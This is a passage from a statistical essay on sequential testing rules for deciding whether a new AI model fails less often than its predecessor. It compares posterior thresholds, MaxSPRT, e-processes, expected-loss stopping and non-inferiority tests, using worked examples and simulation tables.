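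Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that is strict early and relaxes later. With the same two looks, it requires about 99.1% at the first and 95.3% at the second. An evaluator who uses it seldom stops at the first look, but she has almost as much power at the second as someone who looked only once. If she cannot fix the dates of her looks, she can use a spending function, which specifies how much of the 5% she may have used by each stage of the test.

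When the prior is flat and failures are common, these boundaries are equivalent to posterior thresholds. For more complicated models, a designer can simulate thousands of tests in which the treatments are equally good, count the false approvals and raise the threshold until there are few enough. BioNTech and Pfizer's 99.5% and 98.6% thresholds were meant to be calibrated this way. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, as Arjas and Gasbarra describe it, companies may be free to justify a threshold on grounds other than the false approval rate.

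For rare failures, the evaluator can calculate the false approval rate by counting the possible orders in which the two models fail, instead of simulating. If she checks after every failure and agrees to stop after 22, a posterior threshold of 98.7% keeps the false approval rate at 4.8%. She can first approve when the candidate has 0 failures and the other model has 6, or when the candidate has 1 and the other has 8.

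This calibration depends on the limit of 22 failures. If the evaluator allows one more failure, she can also approve at a 6 to 17 split, and the false approval rate rises to 5.2%. An evaluator who reaches the end of a planned test can continue only if she used a rule that allows it, such as an e-process, or planned the longer test from the start.

If she fixes the number of trials instead of the number of failures, the false approval rate depends on the models' failure rate. With 5,000 trials of each model, the false approval rate of the 95% threshold is 0.12% at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but 16.2% at 1 in 500. If she simulated only the lower failure rate, she would probably conclude that the threshold needed no adjustment. She should simulate a range of failure rates and calibrate the threshold at the one that produces the most false approvals.

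### MaxSPRT

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues described the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) for vaccine monitoring in 2011. It uses the same fitted likelihood ratio that performed badly in the coin simulation, but with a threshold calculated for a test of limited length.

To adapt it to model testing, the evaluator calculates the ratio whenever the old model has failed more often than the new one:

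R = 2ᵐ (x/m)ˣ (y/m)ʸ

If the new model has no failures, the ratio is 2ʸ, which is 16 at 0 to 4 and 32 at 0 to 5. If she stopped at a ratio of 20 and allowed up to 22 failures, the false approval rate would be 5.4%. A threshold of 25 would lower it to 4.8%. The rate at 20 is only slightly above 5% because she approves in only one direction and the test is short, whereas the coin simulation looked for a bias either way over 500 tosses.

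The table compares the rules for a test that ends after 22 failures. All except the last check after every failure.

| Rule | Earliest approvals, new to old | False approval rate | Approval rate if the new model halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 95% | 0 to 4, 1 to 6 | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Posterior above 98.7% | 0 to 6, 1 to 8 | 4.8% | 36.1% |
| MaxSPRT, ratio above 25 | 0 to 5, 1 to 9 | 4.8% | 32.9% |
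| Averaged ratio above 20 | 0 to 7, 1 to 10 | 1.8% | 21.5% |
| One look after 22 failures | 6 to 16 | 2.6% | 36.2% |

Much of the apparent power of the 95% rule came from approving models on weak evidence. When the false approval rate is below 5%, every rule approves fewer than 40% of the models that halve the failure rate. Twenty-two failures are too few for any stopping rule to detect such an improvement reliably.

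MaxSPRT allows approval at a 0 to 5 split of failures, earlier than the calibrated posterior does, but then requires 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 8. It therefore suits an evaluator who hopes for a large improvement. The averaged ratio approves fewer good models within the first 22 failures because part of its error allowance is kept for later checks. With this rule, the evaluator can continue testing after 22 failures without exceeding the 5% limit, which she can't do with the other two repeated-checking rules.

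### How much power each method gives up

Schultzberg and Frånberg compared the two approaches in 5,000 simulated tests with normally distributed outcomes. The new version was better by 0.2 standard deviations, and each test could use up to 1,000 observations per version. The planned-look designs used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, while the other methods checked after every pair of observations. One of these other methods was a confidence sequence, an interval for the difference that remains valid at every look. The averages in the last column leave out tests that never detected the improvement.

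| Method | False approvals | Improvements detected | Average observations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 planned looks | 5.1% | 99.6% | 430 |
| 21 planned looks | 5.2% | 99.7% | 421 |
| Confidence sequence | 1.3% | 95.5% | 392 |
| Bayes factor, normal prior | 1.1% | 94.1% | 405 |
| Bayes factor, prior matching the true mix of effects | 0.3% | 89.9% | 478 |

The figures just above 5% are within simulation error of 5%. Stopping early saved a lot of data with every method, since a single look with 99.6% power would need about 920 observations per version.

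The test with planned looks missed about 1 improvement in 250, while the Bayes factor with a normal prior missed about 1 in 17. A Bayes factor of 20 requires a standardised difference Z above 3 throughout the test, whereas the planned-look boundary drops below 2 by the end. The Bayes factor detects clear improvements quickly but still rejects marginal ones that the planned test would accept at its last look. Schultzberg and Frånberg used a strict early boundary and note that a less conservative one would narrow the difference in stopping times.

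The prior matching the true mix of effects had the lowest power. Under that prior, 70% of changes do nothing, so approving any of them requires stronger evidence, though it also gave the most accurate estimates of the improvement. Priors fitted to unrepresentative past experiments still kept false approvals at 1.3% or below, but one of them gave less accurate estimates than the planned-look designs. So a bad prior can reduce power and accuracy while false approvals stay within the limit.

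These results favour planned looks for an evaluator who knows the maximum sample size in advance. But Schultzberg and Frånberg set that maximum so high that almost every improvement was detectable by the end. All the methods would miss far more improvements in a test with few samples relative to the size of the improvement, as tests for rare failures often are.

### Comparing robot policies

Robotics researchers have applied a planned test to a problem much like the evaluator's. A robot policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions, and each trial of a policy ends in success or failure. Someone has to reset the scene by hand between trials, so researchers often run only 10 to 60. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test designed for samples of this size.

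The experimenter chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials. Before testing, a computer goes through every possible pair of success counts at each stage and marks as many as it can as stopping points without exceeding the error allowed by that stage. It checks this limit at many success rates shared by both models, because the experimenter does not know the true rate. Snyder and colleagues spread the allowed error evenly over the trials, though they say other schedules might do better.

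In simulations with up to 500 trials per policy, STEP and two existing methods all kept false positives within 5%, while an ordinary test repeated after each trial did not. One of the existing methods, by Tze Leung Lai, needs a maximum number of trials, as STEP does, but assumes that the average results are approximately normal. The other, SAVI, is an e-process with no maximum.

The methods were then applied to recorded trials of real and simulated robots. The table gives the number of trials per policy before the second policy was declared better under each method. The first task used a 5% error limit and the others 1%.

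| Task | Success rates | SAVI | Lai | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, up to 50 trials | 56% and 92% | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, up to 500 trials | 40% and 56.4% | 192 | 125 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, up to 500 trials | 0% and 3% | 329 | 417 | 225 |

Each number comes from one sequence of results, so small differences could be due to chance. When real robots placed a carrot on a plate, no method reached a conclusion in 100 trials when comparing success rates of 59% and 68%, or 68% and 76%.

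Cube stacking is the closest to a rare-failure test, except that successes are rare instead of failures. At a 3% success rate, 225 trials produce about seven successes on average. If the policies were equally good, one particular policy would get all of the first seven successes less than 1% of the time, so a 1% test could hardly stop much sooner. Lai's method was slowest here, probably because the normal approximation is poor when successes are this rare. SAVI was also slower than STEP, but a researcher using SAVI could have continued past 500 trials.

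### Choosing the next test case from earlier results

Auditors often use early results to decide what to test next. If a model does badly on chemistry questions, they ask more of them. An average over cases chosen this way does not measure performance on a typical case, but an e-process can still test a carefully stated hypothesis.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that every subgroup containing at least 5% of cases meets a minimum standard. The auditor picks a subgroup she suspects, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence from these bets does not grow on average, however she chooses the subgroups. Once it reaches 20, she can report that at least one of these subgroups falls below the standard.

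They tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from medical notes. The model's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The required standard was 83%. Their automated auditor learned from the text without being given the category labels, yet it sampled the less accurate categories much more often.

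If an auditor already knew the worst category and its accuracy, each correct answer would multiply her evidence by 0.58/0.83, or 0.70, and each error by 0.42/0.17, or 2.47. She would need about 17 cases on average to reject the system. This fits a separate experiment on science questions by Zhou and colleagues, in which an auditor with perfect knowledge of the weak subgroup could reject the system after 15 to 25 cases.

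Passing a system is harder than failing it. The auditor has to set a search budget first, and Zhou and colleagues prove that until the budget runs out, the probability that a valid test passes a system is at most the test's error rate. Even after that, a pass means only that this auditor's search did not find a weak subgroup. In their experiments, less capable auditors often passed systems that had a weak subgroup.

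An evaluator comparing two models can also choose prompts based on earlier failures, as long as she randomly assigns each prompt to a model. The limit on false approvals then applies to a new model that is no better on any kind of prompt. It does not cover a new model that is better at coding and worse at browsing, because she could gradually shift to coding prompts and approve the model on those alone.

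### Deciding when to release a single answer

An AI system that writes code may produce a program, test it, revise it and try again. If the system releases the first version that scores high enough, each attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses an e-process to control this risk. The method is for deciding whether to release one answer, not whether to approve a model.

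For each attempt, they compare the program's score with the scores of 170 wrong programs that had done well on similar tasks. Of these, 24 had perfect scores, so even a perfect score is only moderately strong evidence, with a p-value of 25/171 (about 0.15). They convert each p-value into a bet and multiply the results.

They tested this on Python exercises, using a small open model that made ten attempts at each. The release rule could see 30 tests per exercise, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. With a 10% error limit, the rule released nothing on the 30 exercises that the model never solved, and it released an answer on 77% of the 148 that it did solve. A rule based on the model's confidence released wrong programs on 77% of the unsolved exercises, and one that waited for a stable high score did so on 23%. (No false releases in 30 exercises is weak evidence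 for the limit itself, since the rule of three allows a true rate of up to about 10%.)

The guarantee assumes that at every attempt, whatever happened before, a wrong program is no more likely to score well than a program drawn from the reference set. This is hard to believe, because a model that has settled on a wrong program will often produce it again. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, a wrong program scored 96.7% on all ten attempts, and each repetition multiplied the evidence by about 1.19. The evidence reached 5.5, below the threshold of 10. With the same score on every attempt, it would have crossed the threshold on the fourteenth, so the limit of ten attempts, not the e-process, prevented a false approval.

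Clustered failures pose the same danger to the evaluator. An e-process corrects for repeated checking only if a bet on each new result is fair given the earlier results, and repeated copies of one failure violate that condition.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also stop when she has measured a rate precisely enough, whether the result is good or bad. The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a software tool for this, which Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*. By default, the software stops testing once a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 97% posterior probability, is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when further testing barely narrows the interval.

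Pilditch ran nine evaluations, with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each, and recorded when optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points, which is a good result for someone who wants a rough estimate of a model's performance.

It is much less useful for rare failures. An interval from 0% to 4.9% is narrow enough to stop testing, but it contains both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Pilditch anticipated part of this problem. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the limit, so the actual width must be less than 1 percentage point. A width of 1 percentage point is still eleven times the gap between the two rates.

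Under a flat prior, this requires little testing. With no failures, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 trials and narrower than 1 percentage point after 348. Pilditch's statistical model is more elaborate, so its stopping points will differ. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 71% chance of completing 348 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. Completing 348 trials without a failure therefore favours the safer model by less than 1.4 to 1.

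To separate the two rates, the evaluator needs an interval narrower than the 0.09 percentage point gap between them. An interval that narrow takes about 3,900 trials if she sees no failures, and about 23,000 if the model fails once in 1,000 trials.

The nine main evaluations did not test the adjustment for low rates, because the lowest score was about 5%. The adjustment applies only near zero, so an evaluator has to record each failure as a 1 and each safe response as a 0. If she does the reverse, a model that rarely fails will score close to 100%, and optstop will not apply the adjustment.

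A narrow interval does not limit false approvals either. Pilditch reports that in one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. With rare failures, the interval also shrinks fastest when the model happens not to fail, so the evaluator tends to stop soonest after a lucky run. She could use optstop to run fewer trials on common behaviours and more on rare ones, but she would still need one of the error-limiting rules to compare the two models.

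## What the approval rule should protect against

The false approval rate gives equal weight to every approval of a model that is no better than the old one, but these approvals affect users differently. If the new model fails exactly as often as the old one, approving it supports a false claim of improvement without adding any failures. If it fails more often, approving it adds failures for as long as people use it. Rejecting a safer model also causes failures, because the old model stays in service.

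### How often better and worse models pass

Suppose an evaluator uses the flat-prior 95% rule, checks after every failure and gives up after 22 failures in total. She can calculate her chance of approving a model with any failure rate, not just one equal to the other model's, by counting the orders in which the failures could occur.

If the new model fails twice as often as the old one, each failure has a 2/3 chance of being the new model's. A specific order of x failures by the new model and y by the old has probability (2/3)ˣ(1/3)ʸ. The single order that leads to approval at 0 failures to 4 has probability 1/81, or 1.23%. The four orders that first reach approval at 1 to 6 add 0.37 percentage points, the 18 at 2 to 8 add 0.12, and all later approvals add 0.25. The total probability of approving the new model is about 2.0%.

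The table extends this to other models. It assumes that the old model fails once in 10,000 tasks and that an approved model then handles a million tasks, in which the old model would have failed 100 times. The last column is the chance of approval multiplied by the change in failures.

| New model's failure rate, relative to the old | Chance of approval | Change in failures if approved | Average change per candidate tested |
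|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 66.5% | −50 | −33.3 |
| Three quarters | 35.0% | −25 | −8.7 |
| Equal | 17.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 times | 13.4% | +10 | +1.3 |
| 1.25 times | 9.1% | +25 | +2.3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.1% | +50 | +2.6 |
| Twice | 2.0% | +100 | +2.0 |
| Three times | 0.5% | +200 | +1.0 |

Much worse models rarely pass, and slightly worse ones pass more often but do less harm. The average harm is greatest for candidates that fail about 1.5 times as often as the old model.

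### Three streams of candidates

The share of wrong approvals depends on which models a developer submits. Consider three developers who each test 1,000 candidates under this rule.

The first developer's candidates follow the flat prior, so every split of failures between 0 and 1 is equally common. The evaluator approves about 391 of them, of which about 14 (3.5%) are worse than the old model. The approvals are therefore calibrated, as claimed in the Bayesian defence. On average, the approved models fail about a third as often as the old one. But the flat prior implies that a quarter of candidates cut the failure rate by at least two thirds, which few developers could expect.

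The second developer submits 800 candidates that fail as often as the old model and 200 that fail half as often. The evaluator approves about 140 of the equal models and 133 of the better ones, so about half the models she approves are not improvements, even though her posterior was at least 95% each time.

Website tests resemble this second stream. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Among results significant at the 5% level, 18% to 25% were false discoveries, mostly because so many of the changes had no effect. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) estimated in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* that 75% of effects were zero. In their data, stopping at a favourable moment raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%, so most of them would have occurred anyway.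 A new AI model usually differs from its predecessor much more than a website differs after a small design change, so exact ties are probably less common. Nobody has published equivalent figures for model failure rates.

The third developer submits 500 equal models, 100 that halve the failure rate and 400 that fail one and a half times as often. The evaluator approves about 87 of the equal models, 67 of the better ones and 20 of the worse ones, so 62% of her claims of improvement are false. If each approved model handles a million tasks, the better ones prevent about 3,330 failures and the worse ones add about 1,020, so her decisions still prevent about 2,300 failures overall. For the rule to do more harm than good, the worse candidates would have to outnumber the better ones by about 13 to 1.

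### What approving an equal model costs

False claims of improvement still do harm. Assuming that an experimenter who believes she has found an improvement stops looking for a better one, Berman and colleagues estimate that a false discovery means missing an average improvement of 1.95%. That is larger than the apparent gain in about three quarters of the tests in their data. A safety team could similarly drop a promising line of work because the latest model seemed to have solved the problem.

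In the R-bloggers post, the Stack Exchange data scientist points out that a developer could spend five weeks on five features that all pass their tests, and then find that the click rate hasn't moved. In *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* (2026), Spotify says it wants to minimise poor decisions, including shipping and maintaining changes that don't help users. Replacing an AI model also means repeating other safety tests and giving up what people have learned about the old model's failures.

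### Stopping on the expected loss

The posterior probability of being better ignores the size of a possible mistake. Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, objects that it "treats all errors as equally bad", and proposes stopping on the expected loss instead. For failure rates, the expected loss from approving the new model is

expected loss = E[max(p(new) − p(old), 0)]

E is the average over the posterior. The loss is zero if the new model is better, and if it is worse, the loss is the increase in the failure rate. The evaluator also calculates the expected loss from keeping the old model. She stops when either expected loss falls below what Stucchio calls the "threshold of caring", a tolerance so small that she wouldn't mind a mistake of that size.

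Suppose each model has run 40,000 trials, and the new model has not failed while the old one has failed four times. Under flat priors, the new model has a 3.1% chance of being worse. If it is worse, its failure rate is higher by an average of 25 failures per million tasks. The expected loss from approval is the product of these two numbers, about 0.8 failures per million tasks.

If she tolerates an expected loss of 10 failures per million, a tenth of the old model's rate, she could approve much sooner. If the old model has failed once and the new one has not failed after 25,000 trials of each, there is a 25% chance that the new model is worse. If it is worse, it has on average 40 more failures per million. The expected loss is therefore 10 per million, which meets her tolerance even though the posterior probability that the new model is better is only 75%.

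Stucchio shows that the test takes longest when the two versions look identical. For a rate p and a tolerance ε, his approximate upper limit on the number of observations per version is

N = 4p(1 − p) / (πε²)

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a tolerance of 10 per million, this is about 1.3 million trials of each model. His derivation counts differences in both directions, which doubles the loss. Counting only the harmful direction reduces the figure to about 320,000.

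So the evaluator eventually stops even when the results are identical. More data narrow the range of plausible differences until the possible loss is too small to matter, even without evidence of an improvement. She then picks whichever model is ahead, which is why the rule approved about half of the identical versions in Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation.

The tolerance has to suit the failure rate. Stucchio's example for a website is 0.2 percentage points, which is twenty times the failure rate of a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks. With flat priors, if neither model failed, both losses would drop below that tolerance after about 250 trials of each.

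Repeated looks affect this rule too. In the R-bloggers post's simulation, a change lowers a click rate from 0.1% to 0.09%, and the tolerance is 0.001 percentage points. The rule accepted the change in 2.5% of runs with one look after 20 days, and in 11.8% with daily looks. The rule's guarantee, like the posterior threshold's, depends on the prior. When the simulated rates came from the same prior as the analysis, the average loss stayed below the tolerance even with daily looks.

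### When expected loss wins

In their Setting D simulation, Schultzberg and Frånberg compared the rules on regret, the kind of loss that expected-loss stopping is meant to limit. A wrong decision added regret equal to the size of the true difference between the versions, and a right one added none. Each launch of the new version also incurred a fixed shipping cost. The true difference was zero in 70% of the tests and came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 in the rest.

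With no shipping cost, expected-loss stopping had the lowest regret, because choosing either of two identical versions adds no regret. But it launched the new version in about 50% of tests, compared with 18% for a rule that required a Bayes factor above 2. Once the shipping cost passed about 0.003, or 2% of the average real effect, the Bayes factor rule had lower regret. Stricter rules did even better at higher shipping costs.

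At zero shipping cost, expected-loss stopping saved only about 0.001 per decision, if the two rules broke even at a shipping cost of 0.003 and their launch rates differed by 32 percentage points. Schultzberg and Frånberg credit some of its advantage to stopping fastest, but their regret does not include the cost of observations. A developer whose trials are expensive might therefore find it more attractive than Setting D suggests. But replacing an AI model is rarely free, which favours a rule that requires evidence.

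### When one failure can be catastrophic

Expected loss, as defined here, gives every failure the same weight. So does a count of flags at severity 3 or higher, like the one OpenAI published for Astra and Sol. Weighting failures by the damage they do would require estimating the average damage, which may depend on events too rare to appear in any test.

Suppose an ordinary failure does 1 unit of harm, and 1 failure in 10,000 is a catastrophe that does a million units. The average failure then does about 101 units of harm, and catastrophes account for 99% of that. A test that ends after 22 failures has a 0.2% chance of including a catastrophe, so the evaluator is almost always comparing the models on ordinary failures alone, which account for the other 1% of the harm.

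Suppose the new model fails half as often as the old one, but 3 in 10,000 of its failures are catastrophic. Over a million tasks, the average loss is about 10,100 units for the old model and about 15,050 for the new one. The new model still has a 66.5% chance of passing the 95% rule. Given enough trials, it would also pass a rule with a valid limit on false approvals, because it does fail less often.

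Stucchio has a milder version of this problem when he compares revenue instead of purchases. His method assumes that purchase sizes follow an exponential distribution. When they did, it chose the better version in 95.75% of 400 simulated tests. When he drew the sizes from three fixed prices instead, it chose the better version in 81% of tests, because the other 19% had not finished after 8,000 observations and he counted them as keeping the old version. A company can check its assumption about purchase sizes against its sales records, but an evaluator has no comparable record of catastrophes, so her estimate of the average damage would mostly reflect the distribution she chose.

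Running the same test for longer is unlikely to help. After 110,000 trials without a catastrophe, the rule of three still allows a rate as high as 27 per million tasks. At a million units of loss per catastrophe, that would be a loss of up to 27 million units per million tasks, compared with 100 for the old model's ordinary failures. The evaluator can instead use tests designed to provoke catastrophic behaviour, and the developer can limit what the model is able to damage. Neither should let a good record on ordinary failures make up for a bad result on catastrophic ones.

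### Better, or not much worse

A developer may want to release a model because it is more capable or cheaper, without claiming that it is safer. The evaluator then only needs to check that the new model isn't much less safe than the old one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A superiority test checks whether the new model is safer.

A non-inferiority test needs a margin, which is the largest increase in the failure rate that the evaluator would accept. With a margin of a factor of two, she tries to rule out a split of 2/3 or higher instead of a split of one half or higher. Let s₀ be the split she wants to rule out and s₁ the true split. For a single look with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, the number of failures she needs is roughly

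m = [(1.645√(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84√(s₁(1 − s₁))) / (s₀ − s₁)]²

The table converts this into a number of trials per model, assuming the old model fails once in 10,000 trials. Checking the results more than once would raise the maximum.

| Factor | To show improvement, if the new model's rate is lower by this factor | To show it is not worse by this factor, if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360,000 | 260,000 |
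| 1.5 | 920,000 | 750,000 |
| 1.25 | 2.8 million | 2.5 million |

Tests of non-inferiority and superiority need almost the same number of failures. Showing non-inferiority takes fewer trials mainly because two equally safe models produce failures faster than an old model and a safer one. The saving is larger if the new model is in fact safer. If it halves the failure rate, about 200,000 trials could show that its rate is less than 1.25 times the old model's, compared with 360,000 to show that its rate is lower.

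A model with the same failure rate as its predecessor can pass a superiority test only by mistake, however many trials the evaluator runs. A developer who requires proof of improvement for every release would have to reject useful models that are just as safe, or keep testing until one passes by luck. Non-inferiority is a more honest standard for releasing these models, as long as the developer reports the margin and does not describe the result as an improvement.

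Small permitted increases in the failure rate can add up. If each release may fail up to 1.25 times as often as the one before, the fifth new release could fail three times as often as the original. Comparing every new model with the same fixed baseline prevents this, though the developer has to keep the baseline model available for testing.

Arjas and Gasbarra include a margin in their posterior rule, but in the opposite direction. A new treatment passes only if it is probably better than the old one by at least that margin. A negative margin would turn this into a non-inferiority rule, but early approvals would still be a problem. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the new model is less than twice as bad as the old one reaches 96.3% when the new model has 0 failures and the old one has 2. A model exactly twice as bad would produce that count 11% of the time.

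### What strictness costs

Every rule rejects some good models, and stricter rules reject more of them. The table shows the results of applying four policies to the third developer's stream of 500 equal, 100 better and 400 worse candidates. Testing ends after 22 failures, as before, and each approved model handles a million tasks.

| Policy | Equal models approved | Better models approved | Worse models approved | Net change in failures |
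|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 500 | 100 | 400 | +15,000 |
| Posterior above 95% | 87 | 67 | 20 | −2,300 |
| Posterior above 98.7% | 24 | 36 | 4 | −1,630 |
| Averaged ratio above 20 | 9 | 22 | 1 | −1,020 |

Testing is far better than approving everything. But the two rules that keep the false approval rate below 5% prevent fewer failures than the loose 95% rule, because they reject so many better models. The 98.7% threshold would prevent more failures than the 95% threshold only if worse candidates outnumbered better ones by more than about 7 to 1. It would also be preferable if the evaluator considered an added failure more than about 1.8 times as bad as a prevented one, which might be reasonable if users have already learned to work around the old model's failures.

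These figures assume that the stream is known and that no failure is catastrophic. They also leave out the harm done by false claims. The 95% rule does badly on false claims, since 62% of its approvals are not improvements, compared with 43% at the 98.7% threshold.

The decision to release a model and the claim that it is safer can therefore call for different standards. Suppose a candidate from this stream reaches 0 to 4. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that it is better is 96.9%. With the true mix of candidates as the prior, the probability is only 32%, with a 51% probability that it is equal and 17% that it is worse. Releasing it would still prevent about 8 failures per million tasks on average. The evaluator could reasonably approve it, but she should not announce that it fails less often.

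Waiting for stronger evidence can expose users to avoidable failures, and the number depends on how heavily they use the old model. Suppose the old model handles a million tasks a week, and the evaluator can run 50,000 trials of each model a week. A single-look test with an 80% chance of detecting a halved failure rate takes about seven weeks. If the new model halves the rate, users suffer about 360 failures that an immediate release would have prevented. If it fails one and a half times as often as the old model, waiting prevents about 360 failures.

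Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a cost function that includes such delays. It has one cost for each observation, another for a false approval and a third for a missed improvement. If the evaluator had to decide immediately, she should approve when her posterior probability of an improvement exceeds

cost of a false approval / (cost of a false approval + cost of a missed improvement)

A 95% threshold implies that a false approval is 19 times as bad as a missed improvement. That ratio seems too high if the wrongly approved model is as good as the current one and easy to adopt, and it could be far too low if the model might cause a catastrophe.

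In an example with a different cost function, Schultzberg and Frånberg calculate that an experimenter should launch at a Bayes factor of only about 0.42, even though the data then slightly favour no effect. However, their example assumes that the change is either an improvement or makes no difference, so launching can waste money but cannot harm anyone. An evaluator of AI models must also consider that the new model could be worse.

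Arjas and Gasbarra also let a test end without a verdict if the expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected gain. For rare failures, this may be the most common sensible ending. The developer could then keep the old model, or release the new one to a small share of users and count failures there. At a million tasks a week, a 5% share would produce 50,000 results a week, as many as the evaluator's trials. A new model that fails one and a half times as often as the old one would add about 2.5 failures a week, compared with 50 in a full release. A limited release offers much less protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.
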